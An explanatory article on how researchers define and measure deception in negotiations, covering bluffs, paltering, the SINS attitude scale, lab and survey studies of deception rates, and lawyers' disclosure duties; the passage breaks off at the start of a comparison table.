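# How often negotiators deceive, and what it costs them

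## What counts as deception in a negotiation, and how it is studied

A negotiation is a conversation in which two or more parties try to agree on the terms of an exchange, or on how to share a benefit or burden. Each side usually knows things that the other would like to know, such as how much money it has, how badly it needs a deal, or what is wrong with the goods. Researchers call this an information asymmetry, and it gives people a reason and an opportunity to mislead each other. Since the 1970s, psychologists and economists have studied how people use that opportunity. Their results depend heavily on how they define a lie and what kind of bargaining they have people do.

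### A used car and two private numbers

Suppose a woman is selling her car. A dealer has offered her $6,000, so she will take no less from a private buyer. The man who comes to look at it has seen an equally good car across town for $8,000, so he will pay no more. These two figures are their reservation prices, the worst price each would accept. The dealer's offer is the seller's BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement), which is what she gets if the talks fail. The BATNA largely determines the reservation price, though the two can differ a little. If the dealer were three hours' drive away, she might take $5,900 from the buyer to save herself the trip.

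At any price p between the two limits, the seller gains p − $6,000 and the buyer gains $8,000 − p. These gains always add up to $2,000, which is the surplus, or the value the deal creates beyond what both would get without it. Haggling over the price changes how the two split the surplus, but not its size. If they reach an impasse, meaning the negotiation ends without a deal, neither gets any of the surplus.

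If the buyer and seller knew each other's limits, the midpoint of $7,000 would be the obvious compromise. Game theorists call this midpoint the Nash bargaining solution, and Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) used it as a yardstick in *Used Car Salesbots?*, where AI language models haggled over groceries. But the buyer and seller don't know each other's limits. If the seller says she cannot go below $7,500 and the buyer believes her, he thinks there is only $500 to divide, and splitting it evenly looks fair to him.

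| What happens | Price | Seller gains | Buyer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reveal their true limits | $7,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Buyer believes a false minimum of $7,500 | $7,750 | $1,750 | $250 |
| Seller believes a false maximum of $6,500 | $6,250 | $250 | $1,750 |
| Both lie, and both stick to it | No deal | $0 | $0 |

The seller's lie earns her $750 and costs the buyer the same amount. Cramton and Dees (1993), in *Promoting Honesty in Negotiation*, explain that such a lie works because a buyer stops haggling once he no longer expects further concessions to be worth the wait, and a seller who seems to have a strong position persuades him that few are coming. The incentive to lie also hurts honest people. A seller whose minimum really is $7,500 sounds just like one who is lying, so she may have to prove she is telling the truth by holding out or risking the deal.

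So far this is a single-issue negotiation, in which the parties divide only one thing. In a multi-issue negotiation they can also trade. Suppose the seller owns winter tyres that are worth $100 to her and $400 to the buyer. Including them in the deal adds $300 to the surplus, so both can come out ahead. More issues also give the parties more to lie about. Suppose both want the handover to be on Friday. The date is then a common-value issue, one on which both parties want the same outcome, often without knowing it. The seller could pretend Friday is inconvenient, "give in", and ask for $200 in return. O'Connor and Carnevale (1997) studied this trick in *A nasty but effective negotiation strategy*.

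### Five ways to mislead the same buyer

Cramton and Dees define deception as any deliberate act or omission by which one party intends to create or sustain a false belief in another. This covers much more than false statements. Suppose, for example, that a car for sale failed to start twice in the past year, and a mechanic had to fix it both times. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) used this case in their experiments for *Artful Paltering*.

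Suppose a seller knows that her car has had mechanical problems. If the buyer asks about them and she says, "This car has never had problems," she is telling a lie of commission, a statement she knows is false. She could instead reply, truthfully, that the car drives very smoothly and started without trouble last week at −5 degrees Fahrenheit. Rogers and colleagues call this paltering, because she uses true statements to give the buyer a false belief. If the buyer doesn't ask but remarks that the car seems to have had no mechanical trouble, and she doesn't correct him, she is telling a lie of omission.

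Ordinary people can tell these three apart fairly well. When Rogers and colleagues gave 100 online participants the definitions and nine examples to sort, they got 7.9 right on average.

The claim about the $7,500 minimum is a lie of commission, since the seller knows it is false, but researchers set it apart as a bluff because it concerns the seller's own limit. In *Fifty Shades of Deception*, Gaspar, Methasani and Schweitzer sort false information in negotiations into three kinds: reservation prices (such as the $7,500 minimum), interests (such as the pretended dislike of Friday) and material facts (such as the breakdowns). Lies about material facts are the most serious, and in extreme cases they amount to fraud.

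Finally, the seller can fake an emotion. She might act insulted by an offer of $6,500 that pleases her, or pretend to like the buyer. Gaspar and colleagues note that researchers have studied faked emotion far less than false information, although negotiators often use it.

All five depend on intent, which nobody can observe. Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman (2019) argue in *Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations* that the field has been too quick to assume intent, because people caught up in bargaining can lose sight of the ethical side of what they are doing and act against their own values without noticing. In practice, researchers infer intent from knowledge, and call it deception when a negotiator knew the truth but said something else.

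### Does a bluff about one's limit count?

Hardly anyone disputes that denying the breakdowns is deceptive. The $7,500 minimum is another matter.

Schweitzer, DeChurch and Gibson (2005), in *Conflict Frames and the Use of Deception*, separate deception from hard but fair competition, and they count hiding one's real bottom line as fair, along with extreme opening offers. They rely on surveys in which negotiators generally found these tactics acceptable. Gaspar and colleagues collect the arguments for such leniency. Carr argued in 1968 that business resembles poker, where nobody expects candour. Carson argued in 1993 that people may usually misstate their bargaining position when they have good reason to think that the other side is doing so too. A bottom line is also more elastic, meaning imprecise and open to interpretation, than a fact such as whether a car started, and a seller may not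 know hers to the dollar.

Naming a false minimum still fits the plain definition of deception, because the seller wants the buyer to believe something untrue. Cramton and Dees list settlement preferences, including reservation prices, among the main subjects of deception. The poker argument also fits badly with the car sale, where the seller gains from the bluff only to the extent that the buyer believes it. A buyer who really expected every seller to invent a minimum would ignore the $7,500.

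Part of the disagreement is about words. A seller who answers "I'd rather not say" when asked for her minimum has concealed it but not misstated it. For Cramton and Dees, concealment is deceptive only when its purpose is to create or support a false belief. "Bluffing" has no settled meaning. *Deception and Retribution in Repeated Ultimatum Bargaining* (Boles, Croson and Murnighan, 2000) uses it only for threats and promises that a negotiator does not mean to carry out, and uses "misrepresentation" for presenting a highly desirable outcome as the only acceptable one.

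The definition of deception can affect a deception rate (the share of negotiators, negotiations or messages that contain deception) more than any other factor. Suppose that in ten imaginary sales of the car, six sellers overstate their minimum and two deny the breakdowns, with one seller doing both. A researcher who counts limit bluffs as well as lies about material facts would report deception in seven of the ten sales, while one who counts only lies about material facts would report it in two.

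Published studies differ in this way. Miceli-Barone and colleagues score honesty by what a bargainer claims about its own reservation price, so they mainly measure bluffs about limits. Volkema, Fleck and Hofmeister (2010), in *Predicting Competitive-Unethical Negotiating Behavior and Its Consequences*, left out hiding one's bottom line because it was hard to measure, but counted exaggerated offers and pretending not to be in a hurry, along with false statements of fact. They found at least one such tactic in 31 of 33 negotiations, whereas O'Connor and Carnevale, who looked for one trick, found it in 28%.

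A yes-or-no count also treats a minimum inflated by $100 the same as one inflated by $1,500. Schweitzer and colleagues used a game with seven possible moves, from cooperative to competitive, instead of the usual two, to measure how far a sender's message differed from the truth.

### Asking people about their tactics

The easiest way to study deception is to ask people about it. Volkema and colleagues asked participants to rate eighteen tactics, from exaggerated offers to manipulating the other party's professional network, from 1 to 7 for how appropriate each was and how likely they were to use it. The SINS scale, now the standard instrument, comes from the same line of work. Rogers and colleagues asked more directly, surveying 184 mid- and senior-level managers taking a negotiation course at Harvard Business School about how often they misled people by commission, by omission and by paltering.

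In a questionnaire, respondents decide for themselves what counted as a lie. Questionnaires let researchers study experienced negotiators and tactics that seldom come up in a laboratory, such as paying a third party for information. But they record attitudes and memories, both of which may make respondents seem more honest than they were. According to Rees and colleagues, people picture themselves acting on their principles before a negotiation, and afterwards they remember having done so more than they did.

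### Role-played deals with several issues

Researchers observe behaviour by assigning people roles in a negotiation. In the study by Volkema and colleagues, 66 graduate students negotiated in pairs, with one student representing a company that wanted to lease property and the other representing the company that managed it. They had two weeks to settle seven issues by e-mail, including the rent, the length of the lease and parking spaces. Each student had a private table of how many points each outcome was worth.

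Since the researchers wrote the briefings, they know what each party knew. Three coders read the e-mails independently and compared them with the documents. They coded an offer of $400 per square metre as exaggerated because the table ran from $500 to $900, and a boast about the company's growth as a misrepresentation because the briefing contained no such claim. This last rule is weak because a student who invents a growth rate may be lying, or may just be adding detail to a sparsely described role. When one student wrote that he could not negotiate on Saturday because the university was closed, the coders recorded it as pretending not to be in a hurry.

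A common-value issue allows a more precise test of deception, because the payoff table shows each party's true preference. O'Connor and Carnevale could separate people who misstated their preference from people who kept quiet about it when the other side made a favourable offer.

Role-plays let researchers observe deception alongside trades and concessions, and record what each side earned. They are poor at showing whether lying caused the earnings, because participants choose whether to lie, and ambitious bargainers may both lie more and push harder. Rogers and colleagues avoided this problem in one experiment by assigning the lies. All 80 students played sellers, and each faced a buyer who secretly worked for the researchers and told the truth, lied or paltered as instructed. This design isolates the effect of a lie but does not measure how often people lie.

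### Sales with a hidden defect

In one type of study, the seller knows about a fault and the buyer does not. In one of the best-known examples, *Curtailing Deception* (Schweitzer and Croson, 1999), people negotiated the sale of a computer with a faulty hard drive. Scoring is simple because researchers only need to record whether the seller discloses the fault, says nothing about it, or denies it.

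In this simple design, the buyer's questions affect how the seller lies. Schweitzer and Croson found that direct questions were particularly effective against lies of omission but might increase lies of commission. Minson, VanEpps and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth*, compared general questions ("How is the car?") with questions that presume all is well ("It hasn't given you any trouble, has it?") and questions that presume a problem ("What trouble has it given you?"). People disclosed most when the question presumed a problem. A deception rate from this design therefore depends on the questions asked. It also comes from sellers who all have something to hide, which is not true of sellers in general.

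### Ultimatum games with private information

Economists use a still simpler form of bargaining, the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a division of a sum of money, and a responder either accepts it or leaves both players with their fallback payoffs, often nothing. In a version by Boles and colleagues, 110 pairs of business students played four rounds over computers, dividing sums of $27, $47, $25 and $13. A responder who refused an offer received an outside option of between $1 and $5, while the proposer got nothing. In some pairs the responder knew only that the sum was between $10 and $50, and in some the proposer knew only that the outside option was between $1 and $8. The responder could send a message before the offer, and the proposer could send one with it.

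Coders gave each message a 0 for no deception, a 1 for a misleading claim and a 2 for an outright lie, which meant naming a specific wrong amount. A 1 takes more judgment than a 2 because it went to proposers who called an offer fair when it was much less than half of the money. Responders who overstated their outside option, or BATNA, were bluffing about a limit, which also counted as deception in this study.

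In this design, the experimenter knows exactly what is true, real money is at stake, and the experimenter can reveal a lie between rounds and observe what follows. But the design leaves out most of what defines a negotiation. Each round has one offer on one issue, and participants cannot see or hear each other or ask a second question.

### Limits that most of the studies share

The participants are mostly students; those in the study by Boles and colleagues had an average age of 21. The stakes are small. Boles and colleagues described theirs as relatively large, and their players took home about $20 to $27 each. In one online experiment by Rogers and colleagues, a successful sale was worth a dollar. Most studies also have strangers negotiate with each other only once, which Boles and colleagues criticised in 2000; their own pairs met for four rounds. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When Is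 It Legal to Lie in Negotiations?* pointed out in 1991 that behavioural studies also usually leave out the legal consequences of real deals.

Because of these limits, a laboratory rate of deception may be too high or too low for the sale of an actual car, and we cannot tell which from the studies alone. People who will never meet again and cannot be sued risk less by lying, but people bargaining over a dollar also have less to gain from it.

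## Which tactics negotiators approve of, and whether approval predicts lying

Most people who haggle over a car will forgive a seller for an inflated asking price but not for a lie about the engine. Researchers have measured these attitudes by asking negotiators to rate how acceptable they find various tactics. The ratings follow a fairly stable pattern, but they only moderately predict what the same people do when they bargain.

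### Building the SINS scale

In 1983 the negotiation researcher Roy Lewicki proposed five categories of questionable tactics. To see whether negotiators think of tactics in a similar way, Lewicki and Robinson (1998), in *Ethical and Unethical Bargaining Tactics*, collected business students' ratings of various tactics and ran a factor analysis, which groups tactics whose ratings tend to rise and fall together from person to person. For example, if students who tolerate one kind of false promise usually tolerate the others, the analysis groups false promises together. The five resulting groups were much the same in two samples of students and matched Lewicki's categories moderately well.

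Robinson, Lewicki and Donahue (2000), in *Extending and testing a five factor model of ethical and unethical bargaining*, then had MBA students rate 30 tactics on a 7-point scale of appropriateness. According to the mediator Phyllis Pollack's summary, *How SINS ful Are You?*, the sample consisted of 762 first-year students with an average age of 26.5 and about four years of work experience. Five groups emerged again, and the researchers found that 16 items were enough to measure them reliably. Those 16 items are the SINS scale. The groups are:

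- Traditional competitive bargaining, such as opening with an extreme demand or pretending to be in no hurry.
- Misrepresentation, such as giving the other party false facts to support one's position.
- False promises, such as offering future business that one cannot or will not deliver.
- Inappropriate information gathering, such as paying other people to find out the opponent's position.
- Attacking the opponent's network, such as discrediting the other negotiator with his superiors.

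Respondents accept the first group of tactics much more readily than misrepresentation or false promises. The ratings below come from two sets of students who each judged 18 tactics, with 7 meaning "very appropriate". The ratings by MBA students at Harvard and Ohio State are from Ohio State University's *MBA students have clear ideas of what is ethical in negotiations*. The others are from the leasing role-play by Volkema and colleagues.

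| Tactic | Group | Raters | Mean approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretending not to be in a hurry | Competitive bargaining | Leasing role-play | 5.94 |
| Opening with a demand far above what one hopes to get | Competitive bargaining | MBA students | 5.84 |
| Exaggerating an offer | Competitive bargaining | Leasing role-play | 5.52 |
| Misrepresenting information | Misrepresentation | Leasing role-play | 3.85 |
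| Making promises one cannot keep | False promises | Leasing role-play | 2.15 |
| Intentionally misrepresenting facts to support one's position | Misrepresentation | MBA students | 1.99 |

Pretending not to be in a hurry is deception by the plain definition, yet it is the most acceptable tactic in the table. Pollack's summary also puts masking one's BATNA in the competitive group. So negotiators accept some deception, and they draw the line roughly between misleading someone about one's own position and misleading them about facts or future conduct.

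The two ratings for misrepresentation, 3.85 and 1.99, are far apart. The higher rating comes from only 33 people, who disagreed about this tactic more than about the other three that Volkema and colleagues studied closely. Approval also differed between schools, with Harvard students more willing than Ohio State students to embrace most of the tactics. Lewicki had expected this because he thought Harvard students might be more competitive.

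*Ethically questionable negotiation tactics in the Austrian workplace*, a survey of 304 people, supported three groups of tactics (pretending, deceiving and lying) instead of five. Factor analysis can only sort the tactics that a questionnaire contains, so the five categories are useful but not universal.

### Faked emotions and the reasons people give

The original scale mostly covers information and leaves out faked emotion, a common form of deception. Fulmer, Barry and Long's *Lying and Smiling* (2009) compared attitudes to false information and faked emotion, and found that people rated the emotional tactics as more appropriate. A buyer who pretends to be insulted by a price can therefore expect more tolerance than one who invents a rival offer.

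None of these ratings explains why a negotiator chooses a tactic. In *Beyond Rationality*, Kröcher, Kesting and Smolinski (2026) surveyed 495 experienced practitioners about this, using the extended scale, SINS II, and new questions about what drives the decision. The answers fell into three clusters: deliberate weighing of costs and benefits, emotional reaction, and, between these two, behavioural norms and social pressure. Different groups of tactics went with different mixtures of the three.

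This survey suggests that expected gain, the motive usually assumed, is not the only reason negotiators lie. However, the researchers describe their new measure as exploratory, and the survey relies on people's own accounts of their motives. Respondents may later remember an angry lie as strategic, or prefer to blame a planned one on the heat of the moment.

### Approval and conduct in the same negotiation

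To test whether approval predicts behaviour, researchers have to measure both in the same people. Volkema and colleagues gave their students the questionnaire several weeks before the role-play and did not discuss negotiation ethics in class beforehand. The main analysis covers the 33 students who played the company looking for premises. The researchers added up each student's 18 ratings and compared the total with how often that student used any of four tactics: exaggerated offers, misrepresentation, pretending not to be in a hurry, and promises they could not keep.

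The correlation between students' permissive attitudes toward the tactics and their use of them was 0.49, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect positive one. Attitudes therefore accounted for about 24% of the variation in use. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.18 to 0.71, so the true correlation could be weak or strong. Students with more permissive attitudes were also more likely to use one of the tactics in their first message.

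Surprisingly, attitudes to the four tactics themselves were a worse predictor than attitudes to all eighteen, with a correlation of 0.33 that fell short of conventional statistical significance. The questionnaire may be measuring a general permissiveness, which more items capture better, but with 33 people the difference could easily be due to chance.

Approval correlated much more strongly with students' stated likelihood of using the tactics, at 0.70. Many studies of negotiation ethics measure only stated intentions, which would make attitudes look like a better predictor of behavior than they are.

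The most acceptable tactics were also not the most common. Students playing the tenant misrepresented information 25 times and exaggerated an offer or demand 10 times, although they had rated exaggeration as far more appropriate. This is partly because an invented detail about the company was coded as misrepresentation. It is probably also because a negotiator makes many factual claims in two weeks of e-mails but only a few opening offers.

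Adding the four tactics together is also a problem, since the students approved of some and disapproved of others. *Dancing on the Slippery Slope* (2016) criticises the wider literature for treating competitive, questionable and unethical tactics as interchangeable. A high total could come from a student who opened aggressively and otherwise told the truth, or from one who made several false promises.

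What the other party did mattered as well. Volkema and colleagues fitted an equation for the number of tactics a student used:

tactics used = 0.060 × attitude + 0.004 × attitude × counterpart's tactics − 1.984

Attitude scores could range from 18 to 126, and the average was about 67. The equation predicts that more permissive students use more tactics and also react more strongly to a counterpart's tactics. A student with an average score would use two tactics against a counterpart who used none, and 3.4 against one who used five. For a student one standard deviation more permissive (a score of about 84), the prediction rises from 3.0 to 4.7. For a student one standard deviation stricter, it rises from 1.0 to 2.0.

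After adjusting for the number of predictors, the equation explains 41% of the variation, clearly more than attitudes alone do. But the students were responding to each other throughout, so this result doesn't show who provoked whom. Two people might also both use many tactics because their negotiation was long.

Fleck, Volkema and colleagues (2013), in *Truth or consequences*, found similar reciprocity outside the classroom. They had 230 professionals from a large Brazilian financial institution negotiate a property lease online, and tracked seven tactics in the transcripts. Most participants used at least one, and they often answered the other side's tactics with their own. When one side used a few tactics, the other used at least as many in return, but the response was proportionally smaller when one side used many.

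### What people believe about everyone else

Negotiators can also respond to dishonesty they expect. *From belief to deceit* (Mason, Wiley and Ames, 2018) reports four studies on whether people lie more when they think others approve of lying.

In the first, they described three views of negotiation. In one, negotiation is a game in which deception and tricks are natural. In another, negotiators should weigh the pros and cons when deciding whether to lie or cooperate. In the last, negotiators should meet the same standards of integrity as in the rest of professional life. Participants ranked the three by how well they matched their own approach, then guessed what percentage of their peers would rank each one first. Mason and colleagues call the people who ranked the game view first "gamers".

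They repeated the survey in five groups, and every group overestimated the number of gamers:

| Group | Respondents | Average guess | Actual share of gamers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBA students at a US university | 216 | 33% | 10% or 18% |
| US adults recruited online | 125 | 28% | 7% |
| Senior managers of non-profits | 103 | 31% | 4% |
| Chinese undergraduates | 172 | 24% | 6% |
| Turkish executives | 65 | 23% | 8% |

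(The article gives both figures for the MBA students, one in its text and the other in a table. The guess is too high either way.)

Part of the error came from projection, the assumption that others are like oneself. MBA students who were gamers thought half of their classmates shared their view. But students who put integrity first still guessed that 30% were gamers, so projection cannot be the whole explanation. Mason and colleagues attribute the rest to pessimism about human nature, but acknowledge that some gamers may have been unwilling to identify themselves, which would make the guesses more accurate than they appear.

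The cost-benefit view explicitly allows lying when the balance favours it, and between 39% and 76% of each group put that view first, so the last column does not show the share of people who approve of lying. Only those who chose integrity rejected the idea that negotiation has its own ethics, and they were a majority only among the non-profit managers.

The second study tested whether these guesses predict dishonesty. Ninety-eight MBA students filled in the same survey, then role-played five negotiations over six weeks, two about a single issue and three about several. After each one they rated the statement "I was misleading or dishonest" from 1 to 7. A student who guessed that 50% of classmates were gamers scored about 0.6 points higher than one who guessed 20%. The difference was similar between students who ranked the game view first for themselves and those who ranked it last. The guesses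 predicted dishonesty in both single-issue and multi-issue negotiations.

When the researchers put both predictors into one model, they concluded that the guesses were the more reliable one. The link between guesses and dishonesty also depended on how students ranked the game view. Going by the rounded coefficients, a guess ten percentage points higher was associated with about 0.4 points more dishonesty among students who ranked that view first, 0.2 among those who ranked it second, and almost no difference among those who ranked it last. Similarly, in the leasing role-play, the other party's tactics had more effect on students who already approved of such tactics. Both results suggest that approval makes people more willing to deceive when they see or expect deception from others. The dishonesty scores are self-reports, though, and someone who thinks everyone cheats may find it easier to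 admit to cheating.

### Changing the belief

Those results are correlations, so Mason and colleagues also changed people's beliefs directly. In the third study, 190 online participants imagined selling a 2010 Honda Civic whose transmission would very likely need work soon. First, half of them read that 65% of American adults had ranked the game view last, while the other half read that 65% had ranked it first or second. Participants wrote a few sentences explaining why people would think this way. They then received an e-mail from a buyer asking whether the car had any problems, and wrote a reply.

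Among sellers who had read that the game view was popular, 75.8% failed to mention the transmission, compared with 61.6% of those who had read that it was unpopular. These figures include both silence and denial.

In the fourth study, 101 sellers used a chat room to talk to a buyer they believed was another participant but who was following a script. Sellers who got a price in the top quarter could enter a draw for a $50 bonus, and the buyer again asked about the car's condition. The gap was much larger this time. Among sellers who had read that the game view was popular, 85.5% concealed the fault or lied about it, compared with 45.7% of the others.

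Thirteen more sellers had walked out mid-conversation, nine of them from the group that read about widespread honesty. The researchers dropped all thirteen from the analysis, which could have exaggerated the effect. The percentages correspond to 21 of 46 sellers deceiving the buyer in the honesty group and 47 of 55 in the other. Even if all nine had deceived the buyer and the other four had been honest, the gap would have remained, at about 55% versus 80%.

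The writing task is a bigger problem. In the fourth study, one group explained why a reasonable person might lie in a negotiation, and the other explained why a reasonable person might be honest. The first group therefore had a justification for lying ready when the buyer asked about the car. As a result, the experiment cannot separate the effect of believing that others approve from the effect of rehearsing the arguments. It also had no group that received neither message, so it can't show whether the pessimistic figure made people less honest, the optimistic one made them more honest, or both.

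The results give little support to the idea that negotiators who expect others to lie do so themselves in self-defence. In the third study, the message about other people had no significant effect on how suspicious sellers were of their own buyer. In the fourth, it made sellers more suspicious, but suspicion did not predict who would deceive once the researchers controlled for the message. They conclude that the message made deception seem normal. Other researchers have found the opposite pattern, in which negotiators exploit a counterpart who seems trustworthy, and Mason and colleagues accept that some people deceive for both reasons.

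### Why approval and conduct diverge

The simplest reason for the gap between ratings and behavior is that a student loses no money by rating false promises a 2, whereas a seller who mentions the transmission may lose the sale. People also want to look good, to the researcher and to themselves. The students who played the tenant in the leasing exercise used 3.1 of the coded tactics on average, yet rated their own honesty 6.1 out of 7 and their counterparts' 4.8. Rees and colleagues argued that people also expect to behave better than they do.

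Questionnaires also describe tactics in abstract terms that few people would apply to themselves. "Intentionally misrepresent factual information" sounds worse than leaving a question in an e-mail unanswered. But when Mason and colleagues questioned the car sellers afterwards, only 5% in the third study and one person in the fourth falsely claimed to have disclosed the fault. People will apparently admit to a specific act of concealment when they are anonymous, even though few in the surveys said that deception was a natural part of the game.

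Finally, negotiators who rate tactics weeks beforehand cannot know how the other party will behave. If dishonesty depends partly on that behavior, on anger, or on what seems normal, no questionnaire about the tactics alone will predict it very precisely.

This limits how anyone should use a SINS score. Suppose a firm screened its negotiators with one. If the correlation of 0.49 were exactly right and both measures followed a bell curve, about two thirds of the people with above-average approval would also use more of these tactics than average, and the firm would be wrong about the other third. The firm also wouldn't learn who gets the best deals, since Robinson and colleagues found no direct link between willingness to endorse the less ethical tactics and performance. Fulmer, Barry and Long did find that approval of deception predicted results in a role-play, though the relationship depended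 on the kind of deception.

The scale works better for comparing tactics and groups of people. It can show which tactics a profession treats as routine, or whether men and women, who differ on most of the five groups of tactics, differ on a particular one. Comparing ratings of individual tactics is safer than comparing averages for a group of tactics, because two sets of people can have the same average while disagreeing about every tactic in the group. The ratings could also be useful to negotiators. Mason and colleagues based the optimistic message in their experiments on people's real answers and the pessimistic one on their guesses, and they suggest publicising the real answers to reduce deception.

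## How often negotiators deceive

Articles about negotiation often put the frequency of deception at 30% to 100%. That range comes from research, and nobody has a comparable figure for everyday deals. Rates in individual studies have varied from 13% to 94%, largely because the studies counted different things in different situations.

### The 30% to 100% claim

Rees and colleagues write that deception in negotiation occurs "anywhere from 30% to 100% of the time". They cite *Deception in negotiations* (Schweitzer, 2001), a chapter in a book from the Wharton business school. The school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, covered the book and quoted Schweitzer giving the same range, but adding "depending on how you measure it". He also said that deception had occurred 58% of the time in a study he had recently done.

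That qualifier makes clear that the range describes how much results vary with the method of measurement. Readers may otherwise conclude that at least three in ten real negotiations involve deception, which the studies cannot show. The phrase "of the time" also leaves unclear what is being counted.

The lower limit isn't firm either. Volkema and colleagues cite two studies with lower rates. O'Connor and Carnevale found deception in 28% of negotiations, and players in the ultimatum games of Boles and colleagues were deceptive about 13% of the time. Volkema and colleagues also cite Murnighan and colleagues, who found in 1999 that, in negotiations that ended in a deal, 34% of experienced negotiators both made false statements and failed to correct a counterpart's mistaken assumptions. The share who did at least one of these must therefore have been 34% or higher.

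Negotiators' rate of deception comes close to 100% under a broad enough definition. In a leasing role-play, Volkema and colleagues counted even exaggerated offers as deception and found a rate of 94%.

John offers a more careful popular estimate in *How to Negotiate with a Liar*, writing that studies from 1999 and 2005 suggest roughly half of people making deals will lie when they have a motive and an opportunity. The 2005 study is probably the one by Schweitzer and colleagues, which gave people ample motive and opportunity to lie.

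### A game that made lying easy

In that experiment, 111 people in a class exercise each ran an imaginary company that organised tours to a remote part of Central America. Each chose how many tours to run the next year, from one to seven. Each extra tour added $10,000 to the company's profit, and each tour a rival ran reduced it by $20,000. The rival had asked how many tours the participant was planning and had offered to match the number.

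If both companies ran one tour, each would earn $120,000. But a player who secretly planned seven tours and persuaded the rival to run only one would earn $180,000 and leave the rival with nothing. Players wrote down their real decision and a claim for the rival to read. The rival could not check the claim before deciding, and neither player knew who the other was.

On average, players decided to run 5.2 tours but claimed they would run 3.3. Of the 111 players, 63 (57%) understated their plans. The rate rises to 61% without the eight players who had chosen to run a single tour and so had no lower number to claim. These figures imply that the players who lied understated their plans by more than three tours on average.

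The study counted only false statements, and it required every player to make a statement about the one subject they could gain by lying about. In most negotiations, people can also change the subject or say nothing.

### What a direct question does

Silence is particularly useful to a seller who knows about a defect. Schweitzer and Croson ran two studies on what happens when the buyer asks about it. In the first, with 80 participants, direct questions and solidarity between the parties each reduced deception. In the second, with 74 pairs, direct questions reduced lies of omission but may have increased lies of commission. Gaspar and colleagues summarise the second result as fewer self-interested lies overall.

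If the buyer doesn't ask about the hard drive, the seller can mislead him by saying nothing. Once he asks, the seller has to admit the fault, deny it or evade the question. Some sellers who would have kept quiet then tell the truth, because they are more reluctant to lie outright than to leave something out. Schweitzer and colleagues attribute this partly to emotion, since people react more strongly to harm they cause by acting than by failing to act. People also blame the victim less for believing an outright lie, whereas they may hold a buyer who never asked partly responsible for his mistake.

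Other sellers are willing to lie outright but don't need to until the buyer asks. Suppose there are 100 sellers with faulty computers. When nobody asks, 30 mention the fault and 70 keep quiet. When the buyer asks, 60 admit the fault, 10 dodge the question and 30 deny any fault. Asking cuts the number of sellers who deceive the buyer from 70 to 40 but raises the number who lie outright from 0 to 30. A researcher who counted only false statements would conclude that the question made sellers less honest.

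These figures are invented, but many sellers in the chat-room experiment by Mason, Wiley and Ames did deceive a buyer who had asked about the car's condition. So buyers should ask, but shouldn't treat a reassuring answer as proof.

The wording of the question matters too. Schweitzer and Croson advised negotiators to ask more direct questions, but Minson and colleagues point out that nobody had tested which kinds work best in a negotiation. They found that in face-to-face job recruitment meetings, too, questions that presume a problem drew out more undesirable information than general questions or questions that presume all is well. Such questions work because they make the asker seem assertive and well informed.

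However, people thought less of those who asked assertive questions about uncommon behaviour. "What trouble has it given you?" is probably a safe question about an old car, since most old cars have given some trouble. Asking a job applicant what she stole from her last employer is riskier.

### What lawyers say they would do

Professional rules limit how far lawyers may deceive in negotiations. Under Rule 4.1 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which nearly every US state has adopted in some form, a lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of material fact to a third person. The rule leaves room for bluffing because, under an official comment, a client's intentions about an acceptable settlement are not material facts. Lawyers have no general duty to volunteer information, but they must disclose a material fact when silence would assist a client's fraud.

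In *Doing the Right Thing* (2011), Hinshaw and Alberts tested whether lawyers would follow this rule when a client asked them not to. *Gender and Attorney Negotiation Ethics* (2012) also reports the full results. The online survey had 734 respondents from the Phoenix and St. Louis areas. Each imagined representing a man who believed his former girlfriend had infected him with a fatal, incurable virus. The two sides were about to negotiate how much she would pay him not to sue.

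Just before the talks, the client tells the lawyer that his test was a false positive. He is still angry, having quit his job and sold or given away his belongings, and he asks the lawyer not to disclose the news. Staying silent would be fraud even if the lawyer told no new lie, because the client had told his former girlfriend that he was infected and now knows she is relying on that false statement.

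Hinshaw and Alberts then made a milder request of the 592 lawyers who had refused or were unsure, asking them to keep the news to themselves unless the other side asked directly whether he had the virus. Agreeing would also break the rule, so the correct answer to both requests was to refuse.

| Client's request | Lawyers asked | Would agree | Would refuse | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not reveal that he is healthy | 734 | 19% | 62% | 19% |
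| Reveal it only if asked directly | 592 | 13% | 64% | 23% |
| Both requests combined | 734 | 30% agreed to one | 50% refused both | 20% unsure about one or both |

The 13% who would not agree to the broader request but accepted the milder one were willing to deceive by omission. If they kept to the client's terms, they would tell the other lawyer the truth when asked directly.

Many lawyers seem to have misunderstood the rule or believed that confidentiality overrode it, so the 30% is not the share who would knowingly commit fraud. Those who agreed to the first request gave three main reasons: the rules on client confidences, attorney-client privilege, and the client's explicit wish. They rated the importance of the first two above 9.5 on a scale from 1 to 10. Among all respondents, 26% thought that withholding the news was not a misrepresentation, and another 13% weren't sure.

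The survey also measured what lawyers said they would do, and they answered without an angry client to face or a fee to lose. Those pressures could raise the figure in real cases. But lawyers in real cases would also have time to look up the rule or ask a colleague, which could lower it.

Other surveys ask lawyers about negotiations they have taken part in. *Was Machiavelli Right?* (Reilly, 2008) reports two. In the first, from *When Lawyers Move Their Lips* (Peters, 2007), lawyers estimated that lies about material facts had occurred in an average of 23% of their negotiations without a mediator. The survey defined these as lies serious enough for fraud law to cover, which excludes ordinary exaggeration. In the second, which Steven Pepe conducted in 1983, 51% of a national sample of lawyers called "unfair and inadequate disclosure of material information" a regular or frequent problem in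 pre-trial negotiation. Because this figure counts lawyers, it doesn't measure how many negotiations had the problem.

In a more recent survey of 215 lawyers, those who saw negotiation as a game were less likely to correct the other side's mistaken impressions, according to ABA Journal's *Are you completely honest in negotiations?* The lawyers volunteered, so the survey cannot show how common this attitude is in the profession.

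People's answers also depend on whose honesty they are judging. The negotiation consultancy Scotwork asked buyers and sellers how often people lie to seem more powerful than they are. 81% of respondents said the other side did so more often than not, while 85% said they themselves rarely or never did. If respondents are at all typical of the people they negotiate with, the two answers cannot both be accurate. A consultancy's own survey is weak evidence, but the students in the leasing role-play also rated themselves as more honest than their counterparts.

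### Why the rates differ so much

The table puts the main results side by side. The last two rows come from surveys, and the others from observed behaviour.

| Study | Task | What counted as deception | Unit | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boles and colleagues | Repeated ultimatum games | Misleading claims and outright lies | Occasions | About 13% |
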